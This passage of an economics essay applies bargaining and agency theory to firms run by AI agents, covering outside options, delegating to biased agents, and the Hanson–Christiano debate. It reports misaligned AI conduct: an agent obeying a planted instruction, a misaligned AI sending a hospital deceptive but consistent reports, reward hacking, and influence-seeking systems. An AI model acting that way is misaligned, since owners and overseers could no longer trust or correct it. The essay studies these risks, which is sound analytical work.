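Wickelgren took this as a sign that people's sense of fairness does not restore the conventional rule. But fairness could explain part of the result. When the fallback is small, the principle predicts equal shares of the whole sum, which many people would choose without thinking strategically. Large fallbacks are a better test because the principle then predicts that one person gets only the value of the fallback and the other gets all the gains from the deal.

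The theory's predictions also depend on when a player may leave. In the standard game, an owner can leave only after hearing an offer and refusing it, so the agents' side always has a last chance to improve its terms. Shaked showed that if players can leave just after the other side refuses an offer, as they might by hanging up a telephone, there are several equilibria, which differ in whether the other side believes a threat that an offer is final. *Randomly Available Outside Options in Bargaining* covers a game in which players can leave only at random moments. Fallbacks of intermediate value then produce a continuous range of possible settlements, some of them after a delay.

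All these games treat H as a fixed number. But human managers also negotiate their terms, and what they will accept may depend on how they expect the owner to treat the alternatives. In *Bargaining Foundations for the Outside Option Principle*, Abreu and Manea (2025) studied a simple case in which bargaining also determines the value of the fallback. A seller has one item, which is worth h to one buyer and a smaller amount, l, to another. In each round the seller chooses a buyer to negotiate with, and one of them, either the seller or that buyer, is picked at random to propose a price. If the other refuses, the seller chooses again in the next round. The seller is like an owner choosing between a more productive contractor and a less productive one.

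Take h = 100 and l = 80. The outside option principle predicts that the seller sells to the high-value buyer for 80. Abreu and Manea confirm this for very patient players whose behaviour never depends on earlier rounds. In this case, the seller turns to the low-value buyer only with a small probability, but this is enough to raise the price from 50 to 80.

If players can react to what happened earlier, any price from 50 to 100 is possible. Prices are low when everyone expects the seller to return to the same buyer after a failed negotiation. The buyers then hardly compete, and neither has to pay close to 80. High prices depend on a threat of delay. The high-value buyer accepts a poor offer because, after a refusal, the seller would spend several rounds in fruitless talks with the other buyer before returning.

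Abreu and Manea show that two conditions together restore the principle. A failed negotiation with a buyer must not greatly increase that buyer's chances of trading relative to the other buyer's, and the seller must not approach a buyer hoping that the negotiations will fail. Both conditions seem reasonable in many markets, but the first is less obviously true of an owner who depends heavily on one AI supplier. If everyone knows that the owner will return to that supplier after every failed negotiation, the fallback may be worth much less than it appears.

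The seller gets at least half of h in all of these equilibria. If the buyer in each round is selected at random instead of by the seller, the range of prices narrows. With the same values, the price is at least 65 and can still reach 100. Abreu and Manea construct an equilibrium in which it is about 76. If l is 30, the price is always 50 with random selection, but a seller who can choose the buyer may get anything from 50 to 100.

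### Evidence from wages

Economists have measured the effect of outside options most carefully in the labour market, where a worker's fallback might be unemployment or a job elsewhere. In Dale Mortensen and Christopher Pissarides's standard theory of unemployment, a new employee and an employer strike a Nash bargain in which the value of being unemployed is the worker's disagreement payoff. Wages then fall almost as much as productivity in a recession, because unemployment becomes a worse prospect at the same time.

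Hall and Milgrom (2007), in *The Limited Influence of Unemployment on the Wage Bargain*, objected that neither the employer nor the worker would walk away, because finding each other took time and money and both would lose by starting again. They can credibly threaten to hold out instead. Hall and Milgrom's example is General Motors and the United Auto Workers, who prepare for a strike by building up inventories and strike funds. The workers never seriously consider resigning for good, and the company does not consider dismissing them all. If a new law made it more expensive for the company to dismiss its workforce during a stoppage, Hall and Milgrom would expect no change in the wage.

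Hall and Milgrom built a model in which the two sides alternate offers and the job has a small chance of disappearing each day. In their calibration, the applicant's output over the whole job has a present value of 636 days of output, and the applicant would accept total pay worth as little as 616. The two sides settle on 627. The fallback of 616 does not decide the terms, as one worth far more than half of 636 ordinarily would, because waiting is worth nearly as much to the applicant. During the talks, the applicant still has unemployment benefits and free time, which Hall and Milgrom value at 0.71 days of output per day.

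Hall and Milgrom estimated that changes in productivity should make the unemployment rate vary with a standard deviation of 0.68 percentage points. The standard model produced only 0.17. Their model produced 0.68 because they chose the daily chance of losing the job opportunity, 0.55%, to match the estimate. The match therefore shows that the model can reproduce the facts with plausible numbers, but not that employers and workers actually bargain this way.

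A more direct test comes from Austria, where the government raised unemployment benefits for some workers but not others in 1976, 1985, 1989 and 2001. Some workers' benefits rose by as much as 28% in 1985. Austria suits the question because even people who quit can claim benefits after 28 days, so higher benefits improve almost every employee's fallback. In *Wages and the Value of Nonemployment* (2020), Jäger, Schoefer and colleagues compared the pay growth of employed workers whose benefits were raised with that of employed workers whose benefits were not.

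Jäger, Schoefer and colleagues found that wages rose by less than one cent for every extra dollar of unemployment benefits, and in their preferred analysis they could rule out an increase above three cents. If wages came from a Nash bargain with unemployment as the disagreement payoff, they should have risen by 24 to 48 cents. The higher figure assumes that workers capture about a tenth of any increase in their productivity, as other research suggests, and that they spend about a tenth of their time out of work after losing a job. Part of the predicted effect is indirect, because better benefits would also raise pay in the worker's next job.

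They also checked other explanations. Employers might be slow to adjust wages, but pay did not respond after two years either, or among people hired from unemployment, whose wages employers have to set from scratch. Workers might not know about the benefits, but surveys indicate that Austrians know roughly what they would receive. The response was also close to zero among workers who were especially likely to be unemployed for a long time. Collective agreements are common in Austria, but they mostly set minimum rates, and many firms pay considerably more.

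The outside option principle predicts this result when the fallback is too poor to make anyone leave. Jäger, Schoefer and colleagues point out that we would also expect it if a worker's real alternative is another job, or if employers post a wage and do not negotiate. The people hired from unemployment are a problem for Hall and Milgrom too, because applicants without a job draw benefits *while* they negotiate, so in a model of offers and counter-offers higher benefits should raise their pay at least a little. The Austrian evidence counts strongly against splitting the difference with unemployment as the disagreement payoff, but it does not show that Rubinstein's game is the right replacement.

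Workers also have to know what their alternatives are worth. Jäger, Roth and colleagues, in *Worker Beliefs About Outside Options* (2024), asked German employees how their pay would change if they had to move to their next-best employer. They compared the answers with the pay changes of former co-workers who changed employers after being unemployed. Workers whose pay would change by 10% expected a change of only about 1%. They seemed to assume that other firms paid about the same as their own. Workers in low-paying firms were therefore too pessimistic, and those in firms around the 24th percentile of pay underestimated their alternatives by about 10 percentage points.

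In a separate online experiment, Jäger, Roth and colleagues told some participants what similar workers earned. These participants revised their beliefs about their own alternatives, and each 10-point increase in the expected outside wage raised the stated probability of quitting by 2.6 percentage points. These were intentions stated at the end of a survey, and people may quit more or less often than they said they would.

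An owner who made the same mistake could lose more than the tolerance ceiling. Suppose V is 100, human staff would be worth 80 and the AI agents leave the owner with 60. Going back to human staff would bring in an extra 20, but an owner who misjudged the difference as badly as the German workers would expect only 2. A switching cost of 5 would then be enough to keep the owner with the AI agents. The owner would lose 40, although the ceiling is 25 even with the switching cost included. Firms have accountants and can ask for quotations, so they may judge their alternatives better than employees do. But a firm that has not employed human managers for ten years may have little evidence besides its current results.

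### Agents that make no offers

Bargaining theory concerns parties who know what there is to divide and exchange proposals about it. An AI agent doesn't always fit this description. The purchasing agent that obeyed a planted instruction made no demands on the firm and had nothing to gain from the overpriced orders. The size of the loss depended on what the attacker had written and how long the firm took to notice, not on either side's patience or fallback.

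The owner of an AI-run firm usually negotiates with the company that supplies the AI, but mainly about the price. Since V is net of that price, a higher price reduces both V and the amount of misdirection the owner will accept, though it does not by itself cause any agency loss. Suppose that faithful agents would be worth 100 before the owner pays for them and human staff would be worth 80. Under the outside option principle, the supplier can charge 20. V is then 80, the same as the fallback, and the tolerance ceiling is zero. Any misdirection would make the human staff the better choice, unless switching was costly.

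Even agents that pursue aims of their own may have no reason to negotiate. Suppose they already divert 60 out of 100 a year and carry on if the owner complains. During the dispute, the owner gets 40 and the agents get 60. That is the full 100, so a settlement has nothing to add, and the owner's right to make counter-offers is worthless. If the owner's fallback is worth 30, the owner stays and keeps losing 60. In Rubinstein's game, where both sides are equally patient and get nothing during a dispute, the loss would have been limited to 50. If the fallback is worth 50, the owner can leave, or the agents can keep the owner by diverting 50 instead of 60.

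The tolerance ceiling still applies here because it does not depend on bargaining. But the owner receives no offer of 40 and has to infer that figure from results that the agents may understand much better.

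## 1984 to 2002: accepting a biased agent who knows more

In the bargaining models, the owner loses money because the other side can hold out for more, but in standard agency theory the owner loses money even with all the bargaining power.

In Laffont and Martimort's textbook *The Theory of Incentives I* (2001), agency loss arises only when the agent's aims differ from the principal's and the agent has private information, which includes both hidden information and hidden action. If the principal could observe everything, a contract could control the agent perfectly even if their aims differed.

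Laffont and Martimort let the principal make a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, mainly to separate the effect of information from that of bargaining. The agent accepts any contract worth at least as much as its outside option. According to *Moral Hazard* (Macho-Stadler and Pérez-Castrillo, 2016), the best contract has the same main properties if the agent has the bargaining power instead and the principal is guaranteed only a minimum payoff.

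### How much bias is acceptable

Sometimes the principal cannot pay for results and can only choose how much to let the agent decide. Bengt Holmström analysed this delegation problem in a 1984 article. Dessein's *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (2002) compared delegating with asking the agent for advice.

Suppose the mail-order owner has to order heaters for the winter. Demand is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1,000. Ordering 100 too many or too few costs $1,000, and the cost rises with the square of the error, so an error of 200 costs $4,000. An AI agent knows exactly what demand will be, but it always orders a fixed number more than that, called its bias, b.

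An owner who decides alone does best to order 500, which leaves an error between 0 and 500 and an average cost of $8,333. If the agent decides, the error always equals the agent's bias, b. With a bias of 200, delegation costs $4,000, so the owner should delegate. The two costs are equal at a bias of about 289.

Economists usually let the unknown quantity, or "state", range from 0 to 1 and measure losses by the squared error. Deciding blind then costs 1/12 on average and delegating costs b², so the principal delegates as long as

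b² ≤ 1/12, or b ≤ 0.29.

This is another form of the staying condition. A faithful agent would make no errors, so the value gap is the principal's entire loss from deciding without the agent's information, 1/12, and the agency loss is b².

If demand could be anything from 0 to 2,000, deciding alone would cost the owner four times as much, $33,333, and the owner would accept a bias of up to 577 heaters. Doubling the range of possible demand doubles the acceptable bias and quadruples the tolerance ceiling, but an agent with a bias of 200 still costs the owner $4,000. Dessein shows more generally that a principal should delegate if the conflict of interest is not too large relative to the principal's uncertainty.

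The agent's knowledge may also be imperfect. In *The Economics of Advice*, Ottaviani (2000) considers an agent whose information is correct with probability t and otherwise noise, and who cannot tell which. The owner's expected loss from delegating is then (1 − t²)/12 + b², so the largest acceptable bias falls to 0.29t. If the agent's forecasts were noise half the time, the owner should accept a bias of at most about 144 heaters.

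A principal can also delegate while limiting the agent's choices, and Holmström asked which set of actions the principal should permit. In the heater example, the best rule is to cap orders at 1,000 − b. With a bias of 200, the cap is 800 and the average cost falls from $4,000 to $2,933. The cap also makes agents with larger biases acceptable, because the owner now gains from delegating at any bias below 500. At a bias of 500, the cap is 500 and the agent always orders what the owner would have ordered alone.

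A cap is harder to impose on an agent who might leave. *The Economics of Convex Function Intervals* (Augias and Uhe, 2025) shows that, in a standard version of the problem, the principal grants the agent more discretion when the agent has better outside options.

With commercial AI, the principal also controls only some of the limits. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, points out that the vendor's training restricts which recommendations a model will give, and that customers can adjust prompts and workflows only within those restrictions. Park compared versions of Meta's Llama model before and after such training and found that the trained version was much less able to change its recommendation when the business context justified it. The mail-order owner could still program the ordering system to reject orders for more than 800 heaters, but might not be able to train the bias out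 of the agent.

### Asking for advice instead

The owner could also ask the agent for a forecast and then place the order. The agent has a reason to distort the forecast, so this is less safe than it seems. If the owner subtracted 200 from the agent's figure, the agent would add 400, and the owner could not believe any exact figure.

With a bias of 200, the agent can still credibly report whether demand is above or below 100, but nothing more precise. The owner orders 50 if the report is "below" and 550 if it is "above". If demand is exactly 100, the agent would like an order of 300, which is equally far from 50 and 550. It prefers 50 when demand is lower and 550 when demand is higher, so it has no reason to lie. Smaller biases allow finer distinctions, but each range of demand must be wider than the one below it by four times the bias.

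The table applies Ottaviani's formulas to the heaters.

| Agent's bias | Owner decides alone | Owner decides after advice | Agent decides | Agent decides under a cap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | $8,333 | $1,593 | $250 | $233 |
| 100 | $8,333 | $3,083 | $1,000 | $867 |
| 200 | $8,333 | $6,083 | $4,000 | $2,933 |
| 300 | $8,333 | $8,333 | $9,000 | $5,400 |

Delegation is better for the owner than advice whenever the advice contains any information. An owner who delegates can't second-guess the agent, so the agent has no reason to hide what it knows. Halving a small bias roughly halves the owner's loss from relying on advice, but cuts the loss from delegating to a quarter. With a bias between 250 and 289, the agent's advice is worthless, but the owner still does better by letting the agent decide than by deciding alone.

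Dessein also found that a principal who delegates but keeps a veto usually does worse than one who delegates outright, unless the conflict of interest is extreme.

These results depend on the owner knowing which way the agent leans. Suppose the agent is equally likely to want 200 heaters too many or 200 too few. An owner who hears "600" cannot tell whether demand is 400 or 800, so the best order is 600. Ottaviani shows that the owner can follow any recommendation between 200 and 800 and replace any outside that range with the nearer limit. The agent then has nothing to gain by exaggerating. Advice now costs $2,933 on average, less than unrestricted delegation, which still costs $4,000.

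People also don't delegate exactly as the theory recommends. In a laboratory experiment, Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof (2026, *Leveraging private information when interests diverge*) paired managers with better-informed workers. The two wanted the same project in three situations and opposite projects in a fourth. Managers could choose a project after a message from the worker or let the worker choose from a list of permitted projects. Given the experiment's payoffs, a manager who delegated should have permitted all three projects if the chance that the two wanted the same project was above 70%, two if it was between about 52% and 70%, and only one if it was lower.

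Managers who delegated imposed tighter restrictions when conflict was more likely. But the likelihood of conflict had no clear effect on whether managers delegated, and many kept the decision and relied on advice. Relying on advice worked better than the simplest equilibrium predictions suggested, because workers nearly always told the truth when their interests matched the manager's and lied mainly when the two conflicted. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof suspect that a modest number of trusting managers helped, since a worker who might be believed has a reason to keep messages meaningful.

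### Fixed rents and proportional losses

In the heater example, the agency loss stays the same while the ceiling quadruples. Hidden action can have a similar result. Suppose an agent can raise a project's chance of success from 0.4 to 0.8 through effort that costs the agent 10. The owner can't observe the effort and can't fine the agent for failure, perhaps because the agent has no money. Economists call this limited liability. The owner can only offer a bonus, w, for success. The agent makes the effort if

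0.8w − 10 ≥ 0.4w,

so the bonus has to be at least 25. The agent then expects to receive 20, which covers the effort and leaves an agency rent of 10. If the owner could impose fines, a bonus of 15 for success and a fine of 10 for failure would motivate the agent just as well and leave no rent.

The bonus does not depend on what success is worth to the owner. If it is worth 100, a faithful agent paid only for the effort would leave the owner with 70, and the actual agent leaves 60. If it is worth 1,000, the figures are 790 and 780. The loss is 10 in both cases. Macho-Stadler and Pérez-Castrillo make the same point about a more general model with a risk-averse agent, in which the best pay scheme for a given level of effort does not depend on how much the principal values the outcome.

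By comparison, another agent can divert 30% of the faithful value, for example by skimming from every sale. In the table, the owner's fallback is worth 30.

| Success is worth | Faithful value | Tolerance ceiling | Loss to a fixed rent | Loss if the agent diverts 30% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 70 | 40 | 10 | 21 |
| 1,000 | 790 | 760 | 10 | 237 |

The ceiling is nineteen times as high in the bottom row, but the rent is unchanged. The diverted amount is about eleven times as large because there is more to divert. It would be just as large if the fallback were also worth ten times as much, which would lower the ceiling. A higher ceiling does not by itself raise the actual loss, but it does when the agent knows the owner's alternatives and can adjust its take to them, as Niskanen's bureau does when it sets its budget. Which of these patterns fits AI agents is central to the economist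 Robin Hanson's 2019 argument about scaling.

Treating the rent as fixed is a simplification, because higher stakes can make it worthwhile to ask for more effort. Suppose the agent could also raise the chance of success to 0.9 at a cost of 30. The bonus would have to be 200, and the rent would be 150. The owner of a project worth 10,000 would pay this. The loss would then be 15 times the loss on the project worth 100, although success would be worth 100 times as much.

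When stakes are low, the owner may prefer not to pay for effort. If success is worth 40, effort adds 16 to the project's expected value and costs only 10, but the expected bonus would be 20. The owner therefore lets the agent slack. The agent earns no rent, so no one gains the 6 that the owner loses.

### Losses the principal does not notice

Ottaviani's model, developed with funding from Britain's Financial Services Authority, shows how far a hidden loss can exceed the ceiling. He was interested in financial advisers who earn commission on the products they recommend and investors who follow their advice without allowing for the commission.

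Suppose one agent with a bias of 200 heaters advises many shop owners. Some are sophisticated and correct for exaggeration, while others are naive and order whatever the agent recommends. The agent can't tell them apart. If everyone were naive, it would exaggerate by 200 and each owner would lose $4,000. If half are sophisticated, it exaggerates by 400 to try to raise their orders too. The sophisticated owners correct for this and order exactly the right number. The naive owners order 400 too many, which is more than even the agent wants, and lose $16,000 each.

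The naive owners would lose only $8,333 if they ignored the agent and ordered 500. Their loss is almost twice the tolerance ceiling, but they stay because they believe that they are getting perfect advice. In general, the naive owners' loss in the standard units is

(b/(1 − p))²,

where p is the share of sophisticated owners. With a bias of 200, it exceeds the ceiling once p is above about 31%. Teaching more owners to be sceptical would therefore make things worse for those who remained naive, though Ottaviani suspected that this might not hold if nobody could order more than the maximum possible demand.

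The principal would soon catch this agent because heaters would go unsold, but an investor whose portfolio is too risky may not find out for years. Feedback doesn't always correct the mistake either. In a 2025 experiment, experienced software developers still believed that AI tools had sped up their work after the tools had slowed it down. The ceiling limits only the losses that a principal perceives, including losses the principal suspects but can't measure.

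### An AI that may be working against its user

In *Friend or Foe*, Fudenberg and Liang (2025) study a user who knows that an AI system may be misaligned but cannot check whether it is. A hospital must decide which patients to give a risky heart treatment. Treating a patient who needs it is worth 1, treating one who does not is worth −1, and leaving a patient untreated is worth 0. The hospital knows from its records what share of patients need treatment. It chooses some further patient attributes to show the AI, which reports how these relate to the need for treatment. The hospital then treats every group in which at least half the patients need treatment according to the report.

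The AI either shares the hospital's aims completely or wants the opposite. A misaligned AI must keep its report consistent with the records to avoid detection, but this is a weak safeguard. Suppose 40 of every 100 patients need treatment, and the hospital gives the AI an attribute that happens to single out exactly those 40. An aligned AI reports this, and the hospital gains 40. A misaligned AI reports that none of the 40 need treatment but that two thirds of the other 60 do. This also adds up to 40 patients, so the report agrees with the records. The hospital then treats the 60 people who do not need it and loses 60.

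Without the AI, the hospital would treat nobody and get 0. The value gap is therefore 40, but the misaligned AI leaves the hospital 100 worse off than a faithful one would. That loss is two and a half times the ceiling, and the hospital would find no reason in the report to stop using the AI.

Fudenberg and Liang propose limiting what the AI can influence. If 30% of patients need treatment and the hospital reveals only an attribute that 10% of patients have, a misaligned AI can cause at most 10% to be mistreated. It cannot recommend treating the other 90%, because at least half of them would have to need treatment, and the records rule that out. An aligned AI can correctly identify at most 10% for the same reason. Each additional patient the AI can influence therefore adds as much to the best case as to the worst.

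When fewer than a third or more than two thirds of the patients in every known subgroup need treatment, the hospital's choice depends on the chance that the AI is misaligned. If that chance is below one half, the hospital should give the AI enough information to sort patients perfectly. Otherwise, it should give the AI no information. The threshold is one half because a correct treatment does as much good as a mistaken one does harm. If a mistaken treatment did nine times as much harm as a correct one did good, the same reasoning would put the threshold at one in ten.

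Less predictable subgroups call for more caution, because a misaligned AI has more ways to lie. When 40% of patients need treatment, the hospital should trust the AI fully only if the chance of misalignment is below one third. If the chance is between one third and one half, the hospital should hedge by revealing an attribute that just under 20% of patients have. This limits both the possible gain and the possible loss to about 20 per 100 patients.

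A hospital that can also choose how informative the attributes could be does better by selecting ones that might prove a patient needs treatment but could never prove a patient doesn't. A misaligned AI then cannot pick out a group that treatment would only harm. If 30% of patients need treatment, giving the AI some influence is worthwhile until the chance that it is misaligned reaches about 71%.

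In the model, a misaligned AI is completely opposed to the principal's interests, and the principal decides only once whether to use it. An AI with a mild bias would do less damage, and a hospital that kept using the AI would eventually see that patients weren't benefiting. Fudenberg and Liang leave partial alignment and repeated use to future work.

### Delegating everything or one kind of task

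Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) allow for partial alignment in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*. In their model, the principal is uncertain about the agent's values, the accuracy of its beliefs and its reach (the range of opportunities open to it). They ask when a principal should be willing to delegate every decision, and when only decisions of a particular kind.

Delegating every decision requires almost perfect alignment. If the principal learned exactly what the agent believed and valued, the principal would have to agree with the agent's preferences between any two actions. Otherwise the agent would make some decision worse than the principal would have. Even if their values were identical, the principal would need what Herrmann and colleagues call total trust in the agent. This means that whenever the principal learns that the agent expects a quantity to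 be at least some amount, the principal comes to expect at least that much too.

A principal can delegate a particular kind of decision as long as the agent does better on average than she would. In one example, Alice can open a box that contains −$5, $3 or $8, each equally likely, or leave it closed and get nothing. Opening it is worth $2 on average. Bob has seen one of the amounts that is not in the box, so he knows more than Alice. But he values opening the box either $4 more or $3 less than she does, and she doesn't know which.

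If Bob shared Alice's values, his extra knowledge would raise her average winnings to $2.33, so the value gap is 33 cents. With his actual preferences, she would get $1.92, an agency loss of about 42 cents. That is slightly above the ceiling, so Alice should decide for herself. Herrmann and colleagues reach the same conclusion with a score that also penalises missed gains.

Greater reach can reverse the result. In another example, Alice can open three kinds of box and would win an average of 67 cents. Bob has the same beliefs and values but can also open two kinds that pay more, which raises the average to $1.90. Alice would still gain from delegating if Bob kept less than $1.23 each time. She would gain even if Bob tried to minimise her winnings, provided that his worst box was better than her best one. But greater reach can also give an agent access to much worse options, such as forms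 of manipulation that people could not carry out.

This approach works only if the principal can put reasonable probabilities on the agent's values and abilities. Herrmann and colleagues suggest that a principal could learn them by repeatedly choosing whether to delegate and observing the results. In their preliminary simulations, the principal came close to the best policy. They caution that trial and error becomes less useful as the stakes rise. The simulated principal also sees the true payoff after every round, which the mail-order owner would not see when maintenance is skipped and promises go unrecorded.

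## 2019 and 2020: would AI agents take more than they add?

In agency theory, the amount an agent takes can stay fixed or grow as the work becomes more valuable. Starting in 2019, a few economists and AI researchers debated what very capable AI agents would do, and whether people could end up worse off than if they had never used the agents.

### Christiano's scenario

*What failure looks like* (2019), an essay by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, describes an AI catastrophe that begins without a sudden takeover by one powerful system. In the first part, AI makes it much easier to achieve goals that people can measure, such as reducing reported crime, than goals they can't, such as actually preventing crime. People use the measures as proxies for what they want, but over time the measures diverge from what they want. Companies raise profits by manipulating consumers, and police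 forces make people feel safe by hiding failures. People correct the worst problems until the system becomes too complicated for them to understand.

In the second part, training produces some AI systems that seek influence. They do well in training because performing well helps them gain influence. At first they make themselves useful and look harmless. Later, people depend so heavily on automation that they could not recover if many systems failed at once. The influence-seeking systems then have less reason to cooperate, and a war or natural disaster could set off a chain of failures that ends human control.

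An influence-seeking system of this kind would keep the agency loss, L, well below the tolerance ceiling as long as the fallback, H, was worth something. The danger comes once H has lost its value. Christiano expected people to get richer for a while, so V − L rises at first, but the essay does not make clear whether V − L later falls below what people would have had without AI.

### Losses in proportion to value

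In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019), the economist Robin Hanson read Christiano's scenario as a claim that more capable agents take so much more that people become more than slightly worse off, which means L overtakes V − H. Hanson knew of nothing in the large literature on agency problems to support this.

Hanson expected losses to grow roughly in proportion to the value of the activity. If we do twice as much and get about twice the value, the agents' rents roughly double, and so does the value lost because agents do not do quite what we want. If V is the value of the activity and c is the share lost, the loss is L = cV and the principal receives (1 − c)V, which keeps growing with V.

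In the original example, the mail-order owner lost 20% of a faithful value (V) of $2 million. The table shows the owner's income as V grows, with human staff still worth $1 million.

| Faithful value V | Loss stays at 20% | Loss rises from 20% to 50% to 90% | Loss is at the ceiling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $2 million | $1.6 million | $1.6 million | $1 million |
| $10 million | $8 million | $5 million | $1 million |
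| $100 million | $80 million | $10 million | $1 million |

All three columns are consistent with the ceiling, so Hanson's optimism depends on an assumption about how L changes when V rises. The owner gains from a more capable agent if each extra dollar of faithful value adds less than a dollar to the loss. It adds 20 cents under proportional scaling and a full dollar at the ceiling. Hanson's conclusion doesn't require proportionality, because in the middle column the owner still gets richer while the agents' share rises to 90%.

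Proportional losses are most plausible when growth comes from duplicating what already exists. An owner who opens a second, identical firm can expect similar losses from it. It is less clear whether losses stay proportional when V rises because the agents have become cleverer, since they may also become better at hiding what they do.

Hanson answered that the literature has not found smarter agents to be more of a problem, other things being equal. Economists have found agency harder when agents can hide more of what they know and do, results are noisier, an agent is hard to replace, or agents can coordinate. Their models typically assume perfectly rational agents, which Hanson described as infinitely smart, and the rents and failures in them are usually modest. Hanson imagined a twelve-year-old monarch choosing people to run the kingdom, and doubted that the child would do worse by picking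 more capable ones. He thought anyone who considered AI radically different had the burden of arguing for that view.

But a model that assumes perfectly rational agents can't show what happens as agents get smarter. These models usually assume perfectly rational principals too, so they don't describe a principal like a twelve-year-old. More capable AI might also worsen several of the problems Hanson lists, especially hidden actions and coordination.

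In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) conjecture that beyond some level of capability, an agent gains more by making its work harder to evaluate than by doing more of it. The principal could then fall into a "capability trap", in which a more capable agent leaves the principal worse off. Suppose an upgrade raises V from $10 million to $12 million, but the new agents hide so much that L rises from $2 million to $5 million. The owner's income falls from $8 million to $7 million, which is still more than the $1 million human staff would bring in. Wang and Huang give only a partial argument for the conjecture, so it is only a possible exception to Hanson's rule.

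Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, models AI agents that divide a firm's computing capacity between useful work and improving their own scores, for example by passing a test without delivering working software. With one set of the paper's parameter values, and leaving out any risk of harm to other firms, the formulas imply that agents divert 1.4% of capacity to their scores when they have one unit of it, 5.9% when they have ten, and 4.3% when they have a hundred. The share does not keep growing with capacity, but this result depends on Pinter's assumption that each further unit of diversion adds less to the score.

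### When nobody can enforce the contract

The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong objected that the economic literature assumes strong institutions. Courts enforce contracts and punish agents who steal, but institutions might not be able to control powerful AI systems in the same way. Armstrong pointed to politics, where agents have often betrayed their principals completely. For example, Edward V of England was twelve years old in 1483, when his uncle and protector took the throne as Richard III.

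A few deposed child monarchs don't settle whether Hanson's claim about smarter agents is wrong, because advisers and generals have overthrown plenty of adult rulers too. The examples would count against the claim only if children lost their thrones more often than adults. Still, Armstrong's point about enforcement applies to the ceiling as well as to Hanson's proportional losses. Enforcement both limits L and allows a principal to leave and collect H. Edward could not dismiss his protector and rule with someone else's help. A principal who cannot leave receives V − L even if that is far below H, or negative.

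### Ordinary rents and lost influence

Christiano told Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson that his scenario did not require enormous agency rents, as they reported in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* (2020). He thought AI would probably make people richer in absolute terms unless there was a conflict, much as China's rise makes Americans richer. He worried that AI systems would grow rich on ordinary rents and become humanity's first competitors. He argued that people care about their share of influence over the future, not only about their near-term wealth.

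Modest rents can give AI agents a lot of influence if the agents save more of their income than people do. Suppose AI agents take 20% of all income and save it all, while people save a tenth of the remaining 80%. Out of every $100 of income, the agents add $20 to their wealth and people add $8. The agents then own about 71% of new wealth, even though Hanson's proportional scaling holds exactly and people may be far richer than before.

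The tolerance ceiling doesn't prevent this, because it concerns the principal's income. An owner who receives $80 million instead of $1 million has a strong financial reason to keep using the agents, whatever they do with the other $20 million. If the agents eventually use that money against people, everyone may suffer, including those who never hired an AI.

This argument holds only if agents can keep what they take. Niskanen's oversized bureau used up the town's entire gain on unwanted snow clearing, which made nobody rich. Carlier and Davidson suggest that an AI agent's rent might consist of extra computing capacity, and they note that operators switch some systems off after each task, which would make saving difficult. Hanson compared AI systems to slaves, whose owners took most of what they earned above subsistence. If that comparison holds, most of the wealth would go to the AI's owners.

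In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a September 2019 interview, Hanson recalled being baffled when Christiano said he hadn't been describing an agency problem. Hanson took the remaining worry to be about redistribution of wealth, and did not see why AI should cause more of it, or cause it more suddenly, than other large social changes. Christiano considers AI different because earlier changes redistributed wealth among people.

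### What the existing models leave out

Carlier and Davidson concluded that the agency literature provides little evidence for or against AI catastrophe. They searched for models in which the principal is less rational than the agent and found only two, though they did not describe how they searched. Ottaviani's naive investors are arguably another case.

Carlier and Davidson also found that results depend heavily on a model's assumptions, so nobody should expect a general answer to how large AI agents' rents will be. Hanson replied that the same complaint applies to any theory in any field. He has a point, but if modest rents also depend on particular assumptions, someone has to argue that those assumptions fit AI agents.

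Another difficulty is that most agency models assume the principal knows every action open to the agent. This rules out the accidents that Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky had warned about, in which a very capable system pursues its goal in a way its designers never thought of. Carlier and Davidson cite an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which people ask a machine to reverse the acidification of the oceans and the chemical reaction it devises uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere. The economist Daniel Garrett told them it would be easy to model a harmful action the principal hadn't considered. He said economists have paid little attention to the case because the conclusion would follow so directly.

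Hanson objected that principals in ordinary agency relationships are also unaware of many things. Carlier and Davidson accepted that the accident scenario needs unawareness on a very different scale, and that this counts against the scenario. On Christiano's proxies, they mention an observation by Ben Garfinkel that supports Hanson. Garfinkel observed that since the Industrial Revolution, people have relied on more and more proxies and pursued them harder, and life has kept getting better.

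### Why an agent earns a rent at all

Carlier and Davidson originally wrote in their post that agents *will* earn some rents because their interests diverge from the principal's and monitoring is imperfect. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who often writes about AI safety, asked why. He had found a standard model with both features in which the agent earns nothing extra, because the principal makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer. He also thought that competing agents should bid their rents away. Carlier and Davidson agreed that they had overstated the point and changed the sentence to say that AI agents *could* get some rents.

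They reasoned that a principal who can see everything can penalise shirking. That explains why perfect monitoring eliminates rents, but not why imperfect monitoring creates them. For rents to exist, something must also prevent the principal from taking them back. In the earlier example of an agent working for a bonus, the rent arose because the owner could not fine the agent for failure. Competition would not have removed the rent, because a rival who offered to work for a smaller bonus would have had no reason to make the effort.

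An AI agent without money of its own can't pay a fine either. But its developer can retrain it, which no employer can do to a human worker, so it is unclear how far this kind of rent applies to AI. Competition is more useful when agents differ, because the principal can then choose the one that needs the smallest rent or does the least damage.

### A rival AI system as the fallback

So far, the mail-order owner's only alternative has been human staff. If a rival AI system is available, the owner compares what each would actually deliver. Write V₁ and L₁ for the current system and V₂ and L₂ for the rival. Ignoring switching costs, the owner stays as long as

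V₁ − L₁ ≥ the larger of H and V₂ − L₂.

Suppose the current system has a faithful value of $10 million and the rival $9 million.

| Best alternative | What the owner would get from it | Ceiling on the current system's loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human staff | $1 million | $9 million |
| Rival AI that loses $0.5 million | $8.5 million | $1.5 million |
| Rival AI that loses $5 million | $4 million | $6 million |

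A slightly less capable but well-behaved rival cuts the ceiling by five sixths and improves the owner's bargaining position. Under the outside option principle, human staff worth $1 million would be too poor an alternative to affect the terms, and the owner would get $5 million. The well-behaved rival would raise that to $8.5 million.

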